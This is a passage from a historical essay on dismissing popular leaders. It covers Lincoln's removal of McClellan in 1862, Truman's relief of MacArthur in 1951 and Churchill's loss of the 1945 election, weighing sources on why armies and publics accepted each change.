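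Historians still disagree about how good a general McClellan was. Rable lists Bruce Catton, T. Harry Williams, Stephen Sears and James McPherson among his critics, and Warren Hassler, Joseph Harsh and Ethan Rafuse among his defenders. The case against him rests on his failure before Richmond, his incomplete victory at Antietam and his slow pursuit afterward. Richard Striner, quoted in *Abraham Lincoln and George B. McClellan* (Abraham Lincoln's Classroom), adds that McClellan became timid once casualties rose, and that his subordinates had won some of his early victories in western Virginia. His defenders can point out that he built the army, rebuilt it within days of Pope's defeat and ended Lee's invasion. A New York artilleryman called Antietam a "three-quarters success", which seems a fair description of the battle but a generous one of McClellan's whole year. McClellan was very popular,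 but his one important victory was incomplete, so Lincoln risked losing less military skill by dismissing him than a ruler would by dismissing a general who keeps winning. McClellan's case is therefore better evidence about removing a popular general than about removing a highly successful one.

### Choosing the moment

By late October newspapers, cabinet members and Republican politicians were pressing for McClellan's removal. Jay Cooke, the financier who sold the government's bonds, warned Lincoln that the army's inactivity was hurting sales. On 24 October the administration relieved another cautious general, Don Carlos Buell, of his command in the West. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton wanted to remove McClellan too and thought it would do no harm in the autumn elections. Lincoln waited. McClellan was a well-known Democrat whose name drew cheers at the party's meetings, and Lincoln reportedly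 said he saw no reason to make him a martyr.

New York and several other states voted on 4 November, and the Republicans lost heavily. Lincoln signed the order the next day. McClellan's supporters concluded that he was taking revenge for the defeat. A simpler explanation that fits the dates is that he had put off an unpopular act until the voting was over. Lincoln gave a military reason two years later, telling his secretary John Hay that he had privately tested whether McClellan would cut Lee off from Richmond and had removed him when Lee got away. Both explanations could be true, because Lee's troops moved between McClellan and Richmond at about the time of the election.

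On the evening of 6 November, Francis Preston Blair Sr., an old political adviser, went to the White House to argue against the removal. He told Lincoln that the soldiers were devoted to McClellan and that any successor would struggle with "so complicated a machine". Lincoln replied that he had tried long enough to bore with an auger too dull to take hold.

### The handover

Lincoln's order gave the Army of the Potomac to Major General Ambrose Burnside. It also replaced Fitz John Porter, a corps commander and McClellan's most devoted supporter among the generals, with Joseph Hooker. Lincoln let the general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, choose when to issue the order. In a separate letter, Halleck told McClellan to turn over the command immediately, go to Trenton, New Jersey, and report from there by telegraph. McClellan would therefore be far from his army and without troops, but still under military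 orders.

Stanton doubted that McClellan would obey. He sent Brigadier General Catharinus Buckingham of the War Department because he wanted a senior officer to deliver the order with the President's full authority, as Buckingham explained in an 1875 letter to the *Chicago Tribune*, quoted by HistoryNet. Stanton also told Buckingham to see Burnside before McClellan. Burnside was McClellan's friend, had refused the command a few months earlier and openly doubted his own ability. If McClellan had received the order before anyone had agreed to replace him, the army would have had no certain commander and McClellan would have had a reason to stay.

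Buckingham reached Salem, Virginia, by train in a snowstorm on 7 November, then borrowed a horse and rode 15 miles to Burnside's headquarters, according to another HistoryNet article. Burnside refused the command again. Buckingham told him that McClellan would be removed anyway and that if Burnside didn't take the army, it would go to Hooker, whom Burnside detested. Burnside gave in. The two men rode back through the snow to the train, which took them close to McClellan's tent near Rectortown. They arrived at about 11:30 that night.

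McClellan was writing to his wife when the order arrived. He read it, turned to Burnside and gave him the command. He then told his wife in the letter that he was "much surprised" but had shown no feeling, though Buckingham was watching his face closely. In his memoirs he claimed that he had heard about Buckingham's trip earlier in the day and guessed the reason. If so, he had several hours in which to prepare to resist, but he spent them writing about troop movements.

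Burnside asked for time to learn the work. He reported to Halleck on 8 November that McClellan had already given directions for the next two or three days, and that he would use the time to study the army's staff departments. McClellan stayed to help him, which made the change smoother but also kept a dismissed general with his troops while the news spread.

The army reacted angrily, especially its officers. Scores of officers threatened to resign, a serious offence in the face of the enemy. Brigadier General Thomas Meagher issued an order condemning such demonstrations in his Irish Brigade. Brigadier General Andrew Humphreys reportedly wished that the Confederates would drive the abolitionists in Washington into the Potomac. Captain Francis Donaldson believed that if McClellan had turned the army against the capital, everyone would have followed. At McClellan's last review, on 10 November,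 soldiers broke ranks to surround him. Brigadier General John Gibbon wrote that whole regiments were said to have thrown down their arms, and that a general had called out, "Lead us to Washington".

The next day, as McClellan sat in his train at Warrenton Junction, soldiers uncoupled his carriage and rolled it back. William Corby, an army chaplain who described the scene, thought they were determined to keep him. McClellan came out and told them to "stand by General Burnside as you have stood by me", and they let the train leave.

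These accounts may exaggerate the danger. Gibbon was repeating what others had told him about the regiments. William Swinton of *The New York Times* alleged that officers had staged the demonstrations, though he wrote for a paper that supported Lincoln. Alfred Castleman, an army surgeon, thought the loudest mourners were ambitious officers who had hoped to rise with McClellan. The historian Stephen Sears accepts that the cheering was partly arranged but still considers it sincere. Brigadier General John Reynolds, who had shared his bedding with McClellan a few nights before the order, wrote to his sister that the removal had "created less feeling than I feared".

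### Why the army obeyed

McClellan's conduct explains why the protests never became a mutiny. He despised the administration, but he seems to have believed that soldiers had to submit to it. On 5 October he told his wife that his friend William Aspinwall had advised him to accept Lincoln's emancipation proclamation and quietly continue as a soldier, and that Aspinwall was probably right. Two days later he issued an order reminding the army that political mistakes should be corrected at the polls. After his dismissal he told his angry young staff officers that all they had to do was obey orders, and he calmed the crowd at the station.

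McClellan also had an attractive legal route to power. Democrats were already calling him a future president, and Brigadier General George Meade expected the dismissal to put McClellan in the White House. In the model's terms, he had a good deal to lose from a coup, which made it less appealing even if he never thought of it that way. His principles and his interests both favoured obeying, so his behaviour alone cannot show which mattered more.

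It is harder to know what would have happened if McClellan had called on the army to resist. George Ticknor Curtis, a Democratic historian, claimed in 1880 that McClellan could easily have started a revolt. But the generals were divided. Two senior commanders, William Franklin and William F. Smith, welcomed the change, while others grieved but stayed at their posts. A colonel who marched his regiment towards Washington could not have known whether other regiments would join him or stop him.

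Many of the senior officers obeyed out of professional habit, having trained at West Point and served in the regular army. Habit explains less about the ordinary soldiers, most of whom were volunteers who had been civilians two years earlier. Burnside's presence as successor probably mattered more to them. He was popular and a friend of McClellan's, and he rode beside him at the farewell review, so the soldiers could see McClellan accept him. A stranger from Washington, or an enemy of McClellan's like Hooker, would have had a worse start.

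Washington also controlled the army's pay, food, ammunition and horses. McClellan's October letters show how much he depended on these supplies, and on 7 November he was worrying about whether the railways could feed his advance. A mutinous army would soon have run short. But none of the soldiers quoted by Rable or HistoryNet gives this as a reason for obeying, so the army's dependence is better evidence that a revolt would have failed than that fear of hunger prevented one.

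Loyalty to the Union best explains why the army kept obeying after McClellan had gone. The men had enlisted to put down a rebellion, and marching on their own government would have helped the rebels. McClellan appealed to this loyalty in his farewell order, telling them they would always be comrades in supporting the Constitution. Some soldiers also shared the public's impatience with him. A Pennsylvania volunteer compared losing a favourite general to losing a sweetheart, which was painful to imagine but bearable afterwards, since the next might be better.

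### Fredericksburg and the election of 1864

McClellan's successor, Burnside, did no better. He attacked Lee's strong position at Fredericksburg on 13 December and lost more than 12,000 men, over twice as many as Lee. The soldiers obeyed his orders to attack, a far more dangerous test of their obedience than McClellan's farewell parade. Afterwards, officers loyal to McClellan undermined Burnside until he sent Lincoln a list of those he wanted dismissed or transferred. Lincoln instead removed Burnside and gave the army to Hooker in January 1863. A court-martial convicted Porter of disobeying orders under Pope, but the authorities later overturned the verdict.

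After the defeat at Fredericksburg, people again called for McClellan's return, as they had after Pope's defeat, but this time Lincoln did not bring him back. The removal had replaced a commander who was good at preparing men to fight with one who led them into a disaster. McClellan might not have beaten Lee either, but the defeat shows that the success of a dismissal depends heavily on the successor, even when everyone obeys the order.

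McClellan never received another command. He kept his commission until election day in 1864, when he stood against Lincoln as the Democratic candidate. Lincoln won 55 per cent of the popular vote to McClellan's 45, and 212 electoral votes to 21. Soldiers voted against their old commander by a wider margin than civilians did. In the states that counted soldiers' ballots separately, about 120,000 soldiers voted for Lincoln and 34,000 for McClellan, giving Lincoln roughly 78 per cent. These figures exclude soldiers from Illinois, Indiana and New Jersey, which did not let them vote in the field, and from New York, which counted their ballots with everyone else's.

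The vote is an imperfect guide to what McClellan's soldiers would have done in 1862. It covered all the Union armies, and many of the men who had cheered him in 1862 were dead or had gone home by then. His party had also adopted a platform that called for an end to the fighting, which voters still associated with him even though he disowned it. But the result suggests that many soldiers who were fond of McClellan cared more about winning the war, and so would have been unlikely to join a march on Washington.

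## Truman, MacArthur and the support of the other generals

President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur on 11 April 1951, about ten months into the Korean War. MacArthur gave up his commands as soon as he heard, but two-thirds of Americans disapproved of the dismissal, and he came home to argue against Truman's policy before Congress and enormous crowds. Truman had the same legal power to remove commanders that Lincoln had used. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and their chairman) also agreed with the dismissal and defended it before the Senate.

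### A hero and a limited war

MacArthur had commanded Allied forces in the Pacific in the Second World War, accepted Japan's surrender and run the occupation. Americans named him the greatest living American in a 1946 poll, according to *MacArthur vs. Truman*, an article on History.com. This reputation protected him even before his landing at Inchon in September 1950. That summer John Foster Dulles, a Republican adviser to the State Department, returned from Tokyo convinced that MacArthur was past his prime and urged Truman to retire him. Truman answered that the country would not stand for it, given MacArthur's "heroic standing", as HistoryNet recounts.

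Truman and MacArthur later fell out over the purpose of the war. Truman had intervened in June 1950 to drive the North Koreans out of the South. When they fled, he ordered MacArthur to pursue them across the 38th parallel, the old border, and take the North as well. In late November a huge Chinese army attacked and threw MacArthur's forces back. The administration then gave up on taking the North and aimed to hold the old border until China agreed to stop fighting. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998) describes the result as a war of "limited means for limited objectives".

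MacArthur wanted to bomb Chinese bases in Manchuria, blockade China's coast and use Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist army on Formosa (now Taiwan) to raid the mainland. Truman feared that this would start a general war in Asia, perhaps a world war, and considered Europe more important. But MacArthur had some grounds for complaint. American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* points out that Truman had first defined victory as freeing all of Korea, then dropped this aim without telling the voters.

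### The breaches

The US Army's official history, in the chapter reproduced as Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, traces the quarrel to Formosa. In August 1950 MacArthur wrote a message for the convention of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, calling Formosa an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" and attacking the "appeasement" of those who did not want to defend it. The US government was then assuring the United Nations that it had no designs on the island. On 26 August Truman ordered him to withdraw the message. Truman also discussed relieving him that day but decided against it. MacArthur protested that the views were his own and then complied, but a magazine printed the text anyway and the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations quoted it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained why the message could not stand beside official policy, writing that "The President cannot debate with the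 General", in a document quoted in the Truman Library Institute's *Truman Dismisses MacArthur* (2016).

In October MacArthur ignored an instruction to use only South Korean troops near the northern border and sent all his forces there. This breached a military order more directly than anything he told the press, but Truman did not dismiss him for it.

After the Chinese attack, MacArthur publicly blamed Washington's limits on his operations. Truman responded on 5 December by ordering officials to clear every public statement on foreign policy with the State Department and every one on military policy with the Defense Department. The order applied to the entire executive branch, but he meant it for MacArthur. The official history describes MacArthur's earlier remarks as improper rather than disobedient. After the order, any uncleared public statement against national policy violated a presidential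 directive. MacArthur made such statements on 13 February and 7 March 1951, and Truman left him in command after both.

On 20 March the chiefs told MacArthur that Truman was about to announce that the United Nations would discuss a settlement. Four days later MacArthur issued a statement offering to meet the enemy's commander and warning that China would risk military collapse if the United Nations extended the war to its coast and interior. Truman considered this defiance of his orders, but for the moment he only had the chiefs remind MacArthur of the December rule. According to a transcript published by the Truman Library (1951), he told reporters on 17 May that the statement had convinced him he needed a new general in the Far East.

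On 5 April Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, released a letter in which MacArthur said, "There is no substitute for victory." MacArthur had written it on 20 March, before the chiefs' reminder, in reply to a personal letter from Martin. The official history calls it relatively mild and finds nothing new in it. The letter was a weaker breach of the December order than the statement of 24 March, since it was a private reply until Martin released it. But it did more political damage, because it gave the opposition a serving commander's support against the President.

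### From 6 to 11 April

In his diary, also published by the Truman Library (1951), Truman called the Martin letter "the last straw" and "Rank insubordination". He wrote that he had concluded that MacArthur must come home but was keeping the decision to himself.

On Friday 6 April Truman asked four advisers what to do about MacArthur. Averell Harriman, his special assistant, said Truman should have fired him two years earlier. General George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, advised caution because a dismissal might make it harder to get military spending through Congress. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought MacArthur was insubordinate and should be relieved, but wanted to consult General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, before recommending anything. Acheson favoured dismissal but warned Truman to act only once the chiefs had all agreed.

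Truman asked Marshall to reread two years of messages to and from MacArthur. Marshall returned the next morning and said that Harriman was right. The diary records that all four men now advised relieving MacArthur and that Truman told them to prepare the order. According to Korean War Online, Truman also told Bradley to get the views of the other chiefs and report on Monday. If both accounts are right, Truman asked for the order before the chiefs met to consider the question.

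On Sunday Truman discussed the Far East with the Chief Justice, the Speaker of the House and the Vice President without disclosing his intentions, as his diary at the Truman Library shows. That afternoon Bradley, Collins, General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force and Admiral Forrest Sherman of the Navy met at the Pentagon. They agreed that relieving MacArthur was right from a military point of view and told Marshall so. Truman announced his decision to his advisers on 9 April.

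Truman chose Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway to succeed MacArthur. Ridgway commanded the Eighth Army, the main ground force in Korea, and had pushed the enemy back in March and April. Lieutenant General James Van Fleet would take over the Eighth Army. The draft order to Ridgway, printed in WW2DB's *Truman's Proposed Messages Regarding the Relief of MacArthur*, told him that Van Fleet was already on his way and left him to divide his time between the front and his new post. A gap in command would have been dangerous. Shortly before the dismissal, Ridgway had warned his corps commanders to expect a major Chinese attack, according to Korean War Online's *New Direction, New Policy*, another chapter of the official history.

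Truman wanted Frank Pace, the Secretary of the Army, who was visiting Korea, to hand MacArthur the order relieving him at his residence in Tokyo, but a power unit failed at Pusan and Pace never got his instructions. Late on 10 April the White House learned that the news was leaking, so Truman sent the order directly and his press secretary summoned reporters for one o'clock in the morning. (The diary entry held by the Truman Library dates the leak to 9 April, probably by mistake.) In Tokyo one of MacArthur's aides heard the announcement on the radio and told Mrs MacArthur, who told her husband. By MacArthur's account, the official message arrived half an hour later.

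MacArthur immediately had a staff officer, General Hickey, telephone Ridgway, and had Hickey act as commander until Ridgway could fly to Tokyo. In 1862, by contrast, Stanton's envoy had been careful to secure Burnside's consent before McClellan heard anything. Truman's plan for telling MacArthur failed, but the handover still worked, which suggests that it depended more on habits of obedience than on how the order arrived.

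The two governments also treated the dismissed men differently. Halleck sent McClellan to Trenton to await orders. Truman's order, as published by the Truman Library, let MacArthur travel wherever he chose, and he was in San Francisco within a week.

### The chiefs' reasons

Truman's public statement described MacArthur as "unable to give his wholehearted support" to American and United Nations policy and praised him as one of the nation's greatest commanders. It did not accuse him of insubordination. The National Archives' *Proposed Orders and Statement on Dismissal of General MacArthur* (1951) describes the order as a relief "due to insubordination", but that word comes from the catalogue and Truman's diary. The milder wording allowed Truman to relieve a commander in whom he had lost confidence without proving an offence. A formal charge would have invited a trial of a national hero. To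 support his case, Truman released the December order, the chiefs' two messages of March, MacArthur's statement and the letter to Martin on the same day.

The chiefs gave two main reasons. The first, according to Bradley's testimony as quoted in the conservative magazine The Freeman, was that MacArthur had shown he was "not in sympathy" with limiting the war to Korea, which would make it difficult for him to carry out the chiefs' directives. Any superior might replace a subordinate for this reason, even with no elected official involved. Collins invoked the constitutional principle when he testified that the President was entitled to a field commander "more responsive" to his will. The second reason was that MacArthur had broken the rule on clearing public statements.

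At the Senate hearings, the military witnesses argued that MacArthur's conduct was endangering civilian control. They also criticised his plan on military grounds, claiming that it would produce a larger deadlock at greater cost and that bombing China would leave America's air defences "naked". But they did not give poor generalship as a reason for the dismissal. According to Time, they expressed personal admiration for MacArthur and fully backed Truman's decision to fire him, though they agreed that the government had bungled how it was done.

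In a memorandum of 12 January 1951, the Joint Chiefs tentatively agreed to some of MacArthur's measures against China. They later told senators that this agreement had applied only if the United Nations faced imminent defeat in Korea. Time reported that they also conceded the United States might one day have to try his plan. They could therefore support his removal without believing that his strategy would always be wrong.

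Their agreement was not entirely independent evidence against MacArthur. All four served under Truman, and American Heritage notes that MacArthur had made himself intensely disliked among his wartime colleagues. The same article calls their testimony "often glib and evasive".

### The backlash

The best measure of public opinion is a Gallup poll of 16 to 21 April, in which 25 per cent of the public approved of the dismissal and 66 per cent disapproved, according to Swift's *Americans Divided on Truman Firing MacArthur*. Gallup put the same question to people listed in *Who's Who in America*, a directory of prominent professionals and business leaders; 51 per cent approved and 46 per cent disapproved.

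The mail was also hostile, but accounts of it differ. American Heritage reports that 125,000 telegrams reached Washington within 48 hours and that the White House admitted its letters and telegrams were running 20 to 1 against Truman. *MacArthur vs. Truman* says the White House received just over 5,000 telegrams in the first day, three-quarters of them for MacArthur. Some of the gap comes from counting different mail over different periods. Angry people are also more likely to write, so a ratio of 20 to 1 is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. The 3 to 1 ratio is close to what Gallup found.

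Republican leaders met on the morning of the dismissal and decided to demand an investigation of Truman's war policy and to invite MacArthur to address both houses of Congress. Democrats gave way on the invitation two days later. Half a million people lined MacArthur's route into San Francisco. American Heritage puts the crowd at his New York parade on 20 April at about six million, and later crowds at three million in Chicago and one million in Milwaukee. These figures are very rough, and the crowds' motives are hard to judge. MacArthur had not been home for fourteen years, and Truman said he believed people were welcoming the last hero of the World War rather than endorsing a wider war in Asia. But spectators booed Truman at a baseball game on the day of the New York parade.

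About thirty million people listened on the radio to MacArthur's speech to Congress on 19 April. He called the administration's policy appeasement, and Republicans rose to their feet when he claimed that the Joint Chiefs had supported his plan. If the claim were true, a civilian president had overruled the country's entire military leadership. American Heritage quotes a senator who feared that a longer speech could have set off a march on the White House. There is no evidence that MacArthur planned one, and the troops he had commanded were on the other side of the Pacific.

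Truman's cabinet met the next day. *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, April 20, 1951* (1951), a set of notes in the Truman Library, records the Vice President's opinion that MacArthur had been dramatic and effective but that his arguments were faulty. Truman asked cabinet members to follow Acheson and Bradley in their public statements, so he was relying partly on Bradley's reputation as a general to defend civilian control. American Heritage criticises Truman for his earlier habit of using the famous generals of the World War, including MacArthur, to shield his policies, and so teaching the public to trust generals over politicians.

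Truman's approval ratings are a poorer guide to the political damage from the dismissal. *MacArthur vs. Truman* links his record low of 22 per cent to the firing. Gallup dates that figure to February 1952, ten months later, after readings of 23 per cent in November and January. By then the war had continued through months of truce talks. The dismissal may well have contributed to the low rating, but we can't tell from the rating how much.

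### How the anger faded

The Senate's committees on the armed services and foreign relations held joint hearings from 3 May to 27 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Republicans wanted them public and televised. Democrats, who had fourteen of the twenty-six seats, insisted on closing them to protect military secrets. This also denied MacArthur, a superb speaker, a television audience. Officials released censored transcripts every hour, so newspaper readers could still follow most of the argument almost as it happened.

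To help his case, Truman had already leaked the secret White House notes of his meeting with MacArthur at Wake Island on 15 October 1950, at which the general had seen "very little" chance of Chinese intervention. MacArthur replied that Washington had also misread China, despite having far better intelligence than he did. American Heritage considers the reply fair and the leak unfair, but the leak damaged MacArthur's reputation for infallibility.

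MacArthur testified for three days, speaking passionately about the slaughter in Korea and maintaining that the chiefs' views and his own were "practically identical". Marshall, Bradley and the three service chiefs then spent nineteen days contradicting him. Bradley testified that MacArthur's plan would involve the country in "the wrong war". Marshall accused him of harming the troops' morale by condemning the war they were fighting. Republican senators had not expected this and did little to discredit the witnesses, since most of them did not want to attack the entire military leadership in wartime. After Bradley finished, they proposed calling no more generals, but the Democrats called more anyway.

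The testimony did not make Truman popular. In a Gallup poll in late May, 19 per cent of people supported his position and 30 per cent MacArthur's, while half were undecided. In April Gallup had asked about the dismissal, not the two men's positions, so the polls do not measure the same thing. Someone could reject MacArthur's strategy and still think Truman had treated him badly. Even so, after a month of argument, far less than a majority supported MacArthur's war plan.

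The hearings produced no definite conclusions. The official history quotes two findings that it attributes to the committee. The first was that the removal was "within the constitutional powers of the President", though its circumstances had shocked the nation's pride. The second was that MacArthur and the chiefs had not seriously disagreed about strategy, which contradicts what the chiefs had just told the Senate. The history names only nine of the committee's twenty-six senators, eight of them Republicans. The findings were probably the views of MacArthur's sympathisers. If so, even they accepted that Truman had the power to dismiss him.

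MacArthur then damaged his own cause. In June he toured Texas in uniform, accusing the government of cowering before the Kremlin and warning of "insidious forces" at work inside the country. He denied wanting to be president, but few people believed him. On 25 June, soon after the tour, Truman announced that he was ready to negotiate a settlement at the 38th parallel, and truce talks opened on 10 July. In a Gallup poll that November, only 2 per cent of answers about the war were to bring MacArthur back or do what he had suggested. His keynote speech to the Republican convention of 1952 was so dull that the delegates talked through it. The party nominated another general, Dwight Eisenhower. A second American Heritage article observes that Eisenhower had stayed out of public politics while in uniform.

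### Whether the chiefs decided the outcome

American Heritage argues that in the spring of 1951 civilian control depended entirely on the military's loyalty to it. If the chiefs had sided with MacArthur, the article suggests, he might have forced his policy on the government, and no later president would have dared to dismiss a popular general in wartime. The rival view is that the President's legal power was enough and that the chiefs' support only made it easier to use.

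The evidence favours the view that Truman did not need the chiefs' support to remove MacArthur. Truman had decided by 6 April at the latest, two days before the chiefs met. MacArthur obeyed on 11 April, more than three weeks before the hearings began. Eight days later he told Congress that the chiefs agreed with his plan, so he is very unlikely to have given up his command because he thought they sided with Truman on the war. Ridgway took over before any chief had testified, and their testimony could not have restored MacArthur to his post without Truman's consent.

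Schnabel and Watson describe the Joint Chiefs as the body through which Truman controlled the strategy of the war, and their chairman, Bradley, sent the dismissal order as a personal message. If the chiefs had objected or threatened to resign on 8 April, Truman could lawfully have dismissed MacArthur through Marshall or Pace, but it is unknown whether he would have. He later insisted that he had no other choice, but Acheson had already advised him not to act without the chiefs' unanimous support.

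Reducing the political risk of a dismissal can also determine whether a president attempts one. Truman already had the legal power to dismiss MacArthur in the summer of 1950, when he told Dulles that the country would not accept MacArthur's retirement, and again in August, when he considered relieving him and did not. That power did not assure him that his government would survive the consequences.

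The chiefs' support for Truman mattered most after the removal. Congress could not make MacArthur commander again, but it could have held up military spending, as Marshall feared, or made it politically impossible to continue a limited war. By backing Truman, the chiefs took away the best argument MacArthur's supporters had, that an ignorant politician had overruled the soldiers. MacArthur's support also fell for other reasons, including his own testimony and the public's weariness with the war. His Texas tour came after the late May poll, so it cannot explain that result, but it helps to explain why his support never recovered.

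### A commander with a recent defeat

MacArthur was not winning when Truman dismissed him. His November offensive had ended in one of the worst defeats in American military history, and Ridgway had directed much of the recovery. Truman may therefore have removed a failed general, so the case may reveal little about removing a successful one.

Truman denied that he dismissed MacArthur because of the defeat. He wrote in his memoirs that he should have relieved MacArthur in December, when the general began blaming Washington, but had held back so that nobody would think he was punishing him for bad luck. He compared MacArthur's position to that of Eisenhower, who had suffered heavy losses in the Battle of the Bulge. Truman had good reason to present an unpopular decision as a matter of principle, but the timing supports his account, because he kept MacArthur through the retreat and dismissed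 him when the front had improved. The official history also concludes that the defeat apparently did not cause the dismissal.

The defeat near the Yalu River made the dismissal easier. It led MacArthur to complain publicly, which prompted the December order and so gave Truman a rule to enforce. It also gave Ridgway the chance to show that someone else could do the job. At the hearings, it helped the military witnesses counter MacArthur's prestige when Senator William Fulbright asked whether this "infallible leader" had not blundered at the Yalu.

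The April poll shows that the public still gave MacArthur enormous credit for his past victories five months after the defeat, so his case is good evidence about removing a commander the public admires. Like McClellan's, it is weaker evidence about removing one who is still winning. If Truman had recalled MacArthur in October 1950, a few weeks after Inchon, he would have had no clearance order to enforce and no defeat to weigh against the general's fame, and Ridgway would not yet have commanded in Korea.

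## Churchill's defeat in the 1945 election

Winston Churchill lost power in 1945 through a long-overdue general election, whereas Lincoln and Truman each had to decide to dismiss a general and choose when to do it. Churchill had been prime minister since May 1940, leading a coalition of the main parties, and Germany had surrendered two months before the vote. On 5 July, while Britain was still at war with Japan, voters gave the Labour Party a majority of 146 seats in the House of Commons. Churchill resigned when the results came in on 26 July, and Clement Attlee, his former deputy in the coalition, became prime minister the same day.

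### The end of the 1935 Parliament

The Parliament Act of 1911 allowed a House of Commons to sit for five years. Voters had elected the sitting House in November 1935, so its term was due to end in 1940, during the German bombing of British cities. The government asked for another year, arguing that an election was possible but would be "exceedingly difficult" because people had moved and the electoral registers were going out of date (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 October 1940 vol 365 cc1046-94*, 1940). Ministers also considered taking a power to prolong Parliament by order, subject to the House's approval, according to Hansard for October 1941. Instead, they introduced a new bill every year. Parliament extended its life five times, by a year each time, and would otherwise have expired.

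Churchill introduced the last of these bills. In his speech (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 October 1944 vol 404 cc662-712*), he said that it would be wrong to continue the Parliament beyond the end of the German war. Nobody under 30 had ever voted in a general election. He warned that Japan might hold out for 18 months or more after Germany fell, and he called a further prolongation of two or three years "a very serious constitutional lapse". He would make an exception only if all the parties agreed to stay together until Japan was beaten. Arthur Greenwood, replying for Labour, promised that his party would support the war against Japan whatever happened at an election, so voters could replace the government without giving up that war.

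According to Bogdanor's *The General Election, 1945* (2014), Churchill asked the Labour leaders in May 1945 to remain in the coalition until Japan's defeat and suggested a referendum to approve delaying the election. Attlee agreed, after adding a sentence to Churchill's letter that promised work on social security and full employment. But Labour's National Executive rejected the plan with only three members dissenting, and the party conference rejected it almost unanimously. Attlee then wrote to Churchill to refuse the offer. On 23 May Churchill formed a mainly Conservative caretaker government to hold office until the election.

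The Labour Party's vote to fight an election led to Churchill's fall, and Bogdanor writes that the party ejected him just as it had put him into office in 1940. But the vote did not require members to accuse him of failure, and most of their leaders expected him to win.

### Approval of Churchill and support for Labour

For two years before the election, separate questions in polls by the British Institute of Public Opinion, Gallup's British organisation, showed public approval of Churchill but a Labour lead over his Conservative Party. In June 1943, 93 per cent approved of him as prime minister, according to *British Institute of Public Opinion Results* (1943), which the Ministry of Information, the wartime propaganda department, circulated in secret. Labour led the Conservatives by seven points that month.

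| Date | Approve of Churchill (%) | Labour (%) | Conservatives and allies (%) | Labour lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | 93 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| November and December 1943 | 91 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| January 1944 | 89 | – | – | – |
| February 1945 | – | – | – | about 20 |
| May 1945 | 83 | – | – | – |
| Final poll, July 1945 | – | 47 | 41 | 6 |
| Votes cast, July 1945 | – | 48 | 40 | 8 |

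Churchill's rating was 89 per cent in January 1944, according to the Ministry of Information (1944), and Bogdanor puts its wartime low at 78 per cent. Ministry officials did not trust the voting figures. They noted that the December 1943 poll deserved "extreme caution" because its question mentioned no personalities, which were likely to matter. Their objection was sensible, since 14 per cent of the sample were uncertain or would not vote, and Churchill's name might have brought many people back to the Conservatives. Some probably did come back, as Labour's lead had shrunk by more than half by the election. The final poll was within about a point of each party's result, as The Independent's *Election Shocker* reports, but opinion polls were too new for many people to believe them.

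*Winston Churchill and the British Public* (Sinclair, 2004) uses surveys by Mass-Observation, a social research organisation that recorded everyday opinion. In June 1941 people were evenly divided on whether they wanted Churchill as prime minister after the war. By early 1944, 62 per cent did not want him. Gallup found at almost the same time that 89 per cent approved of him as prime minister. Even allowing for differences between the two samples, many people must have approved of him as prime minister but wanted somebody else after the war.

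### The result and the forces' vote

Churchill was in the bath on the morning of 26 July when a naval captain, Richard Pim, told him that Labour had already gained ten seats (Hill 2026, *Winston Churchill and the 1945 general election*). Labour won 393 seats with about 12 million votes, and the Conservatives won 197 with 9.1 million. At the previous election the Conservatives had won 387 seats and Labour 154. The swing to Labour, which is the average of Labour's gain in vote share and the loss by the Conservatives and their allies, was about 12 percentage points. Turnout was 73 per cent.

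Officials had three weeks between the vote and the count to bring home the ballots of servicemen overseas. Churchill had insisted in 1944 that soldiers had "more right to vote than anyone else in the country", and many people have since credited or blamed them for his defeat. There were earlier signs of their mood, such as a 1944 mock election among soldiers in Egypt in which Labour won 119 seats and the Conservatives 17, according to The Independent. The army also ran current affairs classes, which some Conservatives considered left-wing propaganda.

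Bogdanor accepts that most of the service vote went to Labour but doubts that it decided the election. Only two-thirds of eligible servicemen registered, and turnout was 59 per cent. If that means 59 per cent of those registered, about four in ten eligible servicemen voted. Servicemen were also younger than the average voter, so they would probably have leaned towards Labour without any army classes. The mock election is weak evidence of how the forces as a whole voted, because it included only men in one place who were interested enough in politics to take part. Still, it is safe to say that a great many servicemen voted to replace Churchill, who had directed the war they were fighting.

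### Why Labour won

The best-supported explanation is that people cared about homes, jobs and social security, and trusted Labour to provide them. In December 1942 the economist William Beveridge published a report proposing a national system of social insurance. The Independent describes long queues to buy it and army commanders asking urgently for copies. When Parliament debated it in February 1943, the coalition praised it but would not promise to carry it out until the country knew what it could afford. This reminded people of promises politicians had broken after the First World War. Of the 119 MPs who voted against the government's position, 97 were Labour. Labour's ministers had supported that position, but the revolt by almost all the party's other MPs let Labour claim the report as its own.

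Churchill's wartime priorities made his position on housing and jobs worse. In a broadcast in March 1944 he set an "absolute rule" that nothing done about housing should prolong the war. The government's own monitors, whom Sinclair quotes, found that the main reaction was disappointment. In the poll of December 1943, 51 per cent had called jobs and demobilisation the most urgent domestic problem after the war, and 23 per cent had said housing. By March 1945, 59 per cent said housing was the most important problem facing the government. The Conservative manifesto dealt with foreign affairs and defence first and promised 220,000 new homes in two years. Labour spoke of four to five million, though perhaps not over the same period. LSE's *Why did the Conservatives lose the 1945 election* points out that Conservative leaders put great energy into planning for peace from 1943. However, they failed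 to convince voters that they cared as much about this work as about the war.

It is harder to say when these hopes turned people against the Conservatives. In February 1940, 51 per cent supported Neville Chamberlain's Conservative-led government and 27 per cent the opposition. When Gallup next asked, in June 1943, Labour was ahead. The Beveridge Report was published between the two polls, but the same period included the defeat in France, the formation of the coalition, and the alliance with the Soviet Union, whose resistance to Germany many people attributed to socialist planning. The polls cannot separate the effects of these events.

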